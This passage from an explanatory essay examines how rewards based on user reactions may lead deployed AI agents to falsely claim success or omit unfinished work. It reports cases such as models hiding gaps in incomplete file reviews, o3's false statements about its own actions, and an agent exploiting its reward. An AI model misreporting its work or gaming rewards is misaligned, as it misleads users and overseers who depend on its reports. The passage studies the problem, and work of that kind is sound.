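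An accuracy score has to cover omissions as well as false statements. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8 percent of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but in another 65.9 percent its report did not mention the gap. A company that penalised only explicit falsehoods would rate Grok the most honest model, and training on that score could teach other agents to omit gaps in their work.

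This kind of score can't replace a check of the work, because the agent's record in the sales tax example can't show whether customers still pay twice. A sensible approach would be to use a program and a language model to compare every report with the agent's record, which takes little effort, and to inspect the finished work only in a random sample.

### When the pressure is weak

The incentive in the example depends on users reacting very differently to an admission of failure than to a false claim of success. In some settings, the difference is small or reversed.

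Visible results make false claims risky. If an agent reports that it has moved a button and the button is still in the old place, perhaps 90 percent of users will object. A false claim then earns 0.1, less than the 0.2 for admitting failure. Expert users have a similar effect because they notice more. Potts and Sudhof suggest that both factors may explain why visible failures were most closely associated with software development. The Qwen Team's feedback came from senior engineers, so it may be more reliable than feedback from beginners.

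The company has a financial reason to care about failures that surface later. Fin cancels its charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and a client who keeps finding unsolved cases may leave. But this affects the agent only if the company uses those later outcomes to choose or train it.

The pressure is also weak when the agent rarely fails. With ten failures per thousand sessions instead of 300, the confident agent would gain only five extra labels. Better models should fail less often, though users also give them harder tasks. The growth of vibe coding may increase the pressure. In *SWE-chat*, its share of sessions rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to more than half in recent months. If those developers read less of the code, they will catch fewer false reports.

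### Evidence from deployed agents

No published study seems to show that labels based on how sessions end made a deployed agent falsely claim success more often. The closest evidence is partial. Williams and colleagues showed that training on early approval can produce false booking confirmations, but their users were simulated. Jackson and colleagues trained a deployed agent on live reactions and found that it exploited the reward, but the two cases they describe involved broken tool calls and unnecessary questions.

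False reports make up a growing share of developers' complaints. Tang and colleagues suggest the reason may be that current rewards favour responses that sound complete, since honest reporting is harder to measure. They didn't test this, and the logs they studied don't show how companies trained the agents.

Smyth and colleagues also leave the cause open. The evaluators used in training may have been unable to tell finished work from a convincing claim, so claims earned rewards. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. In that case, training never taught them the difference between finishing and claiming to finish, and the difference appeared only on harder tasks. If this second explanation is right, agents could make false claims even if no company had ever rewarded silence.

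The clearest link between a reward and false claims in a released model comes from OpenAI's o3. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false statements about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The reward came from graders used in training, not from customers who left without replying. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks, rewarded honest admissions of failure, and reported that this reduced the problem. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete file reviews. Those reviews were long but possible, so a model that had learned to admit when a task can't be done might still not admit that it had stopped early.
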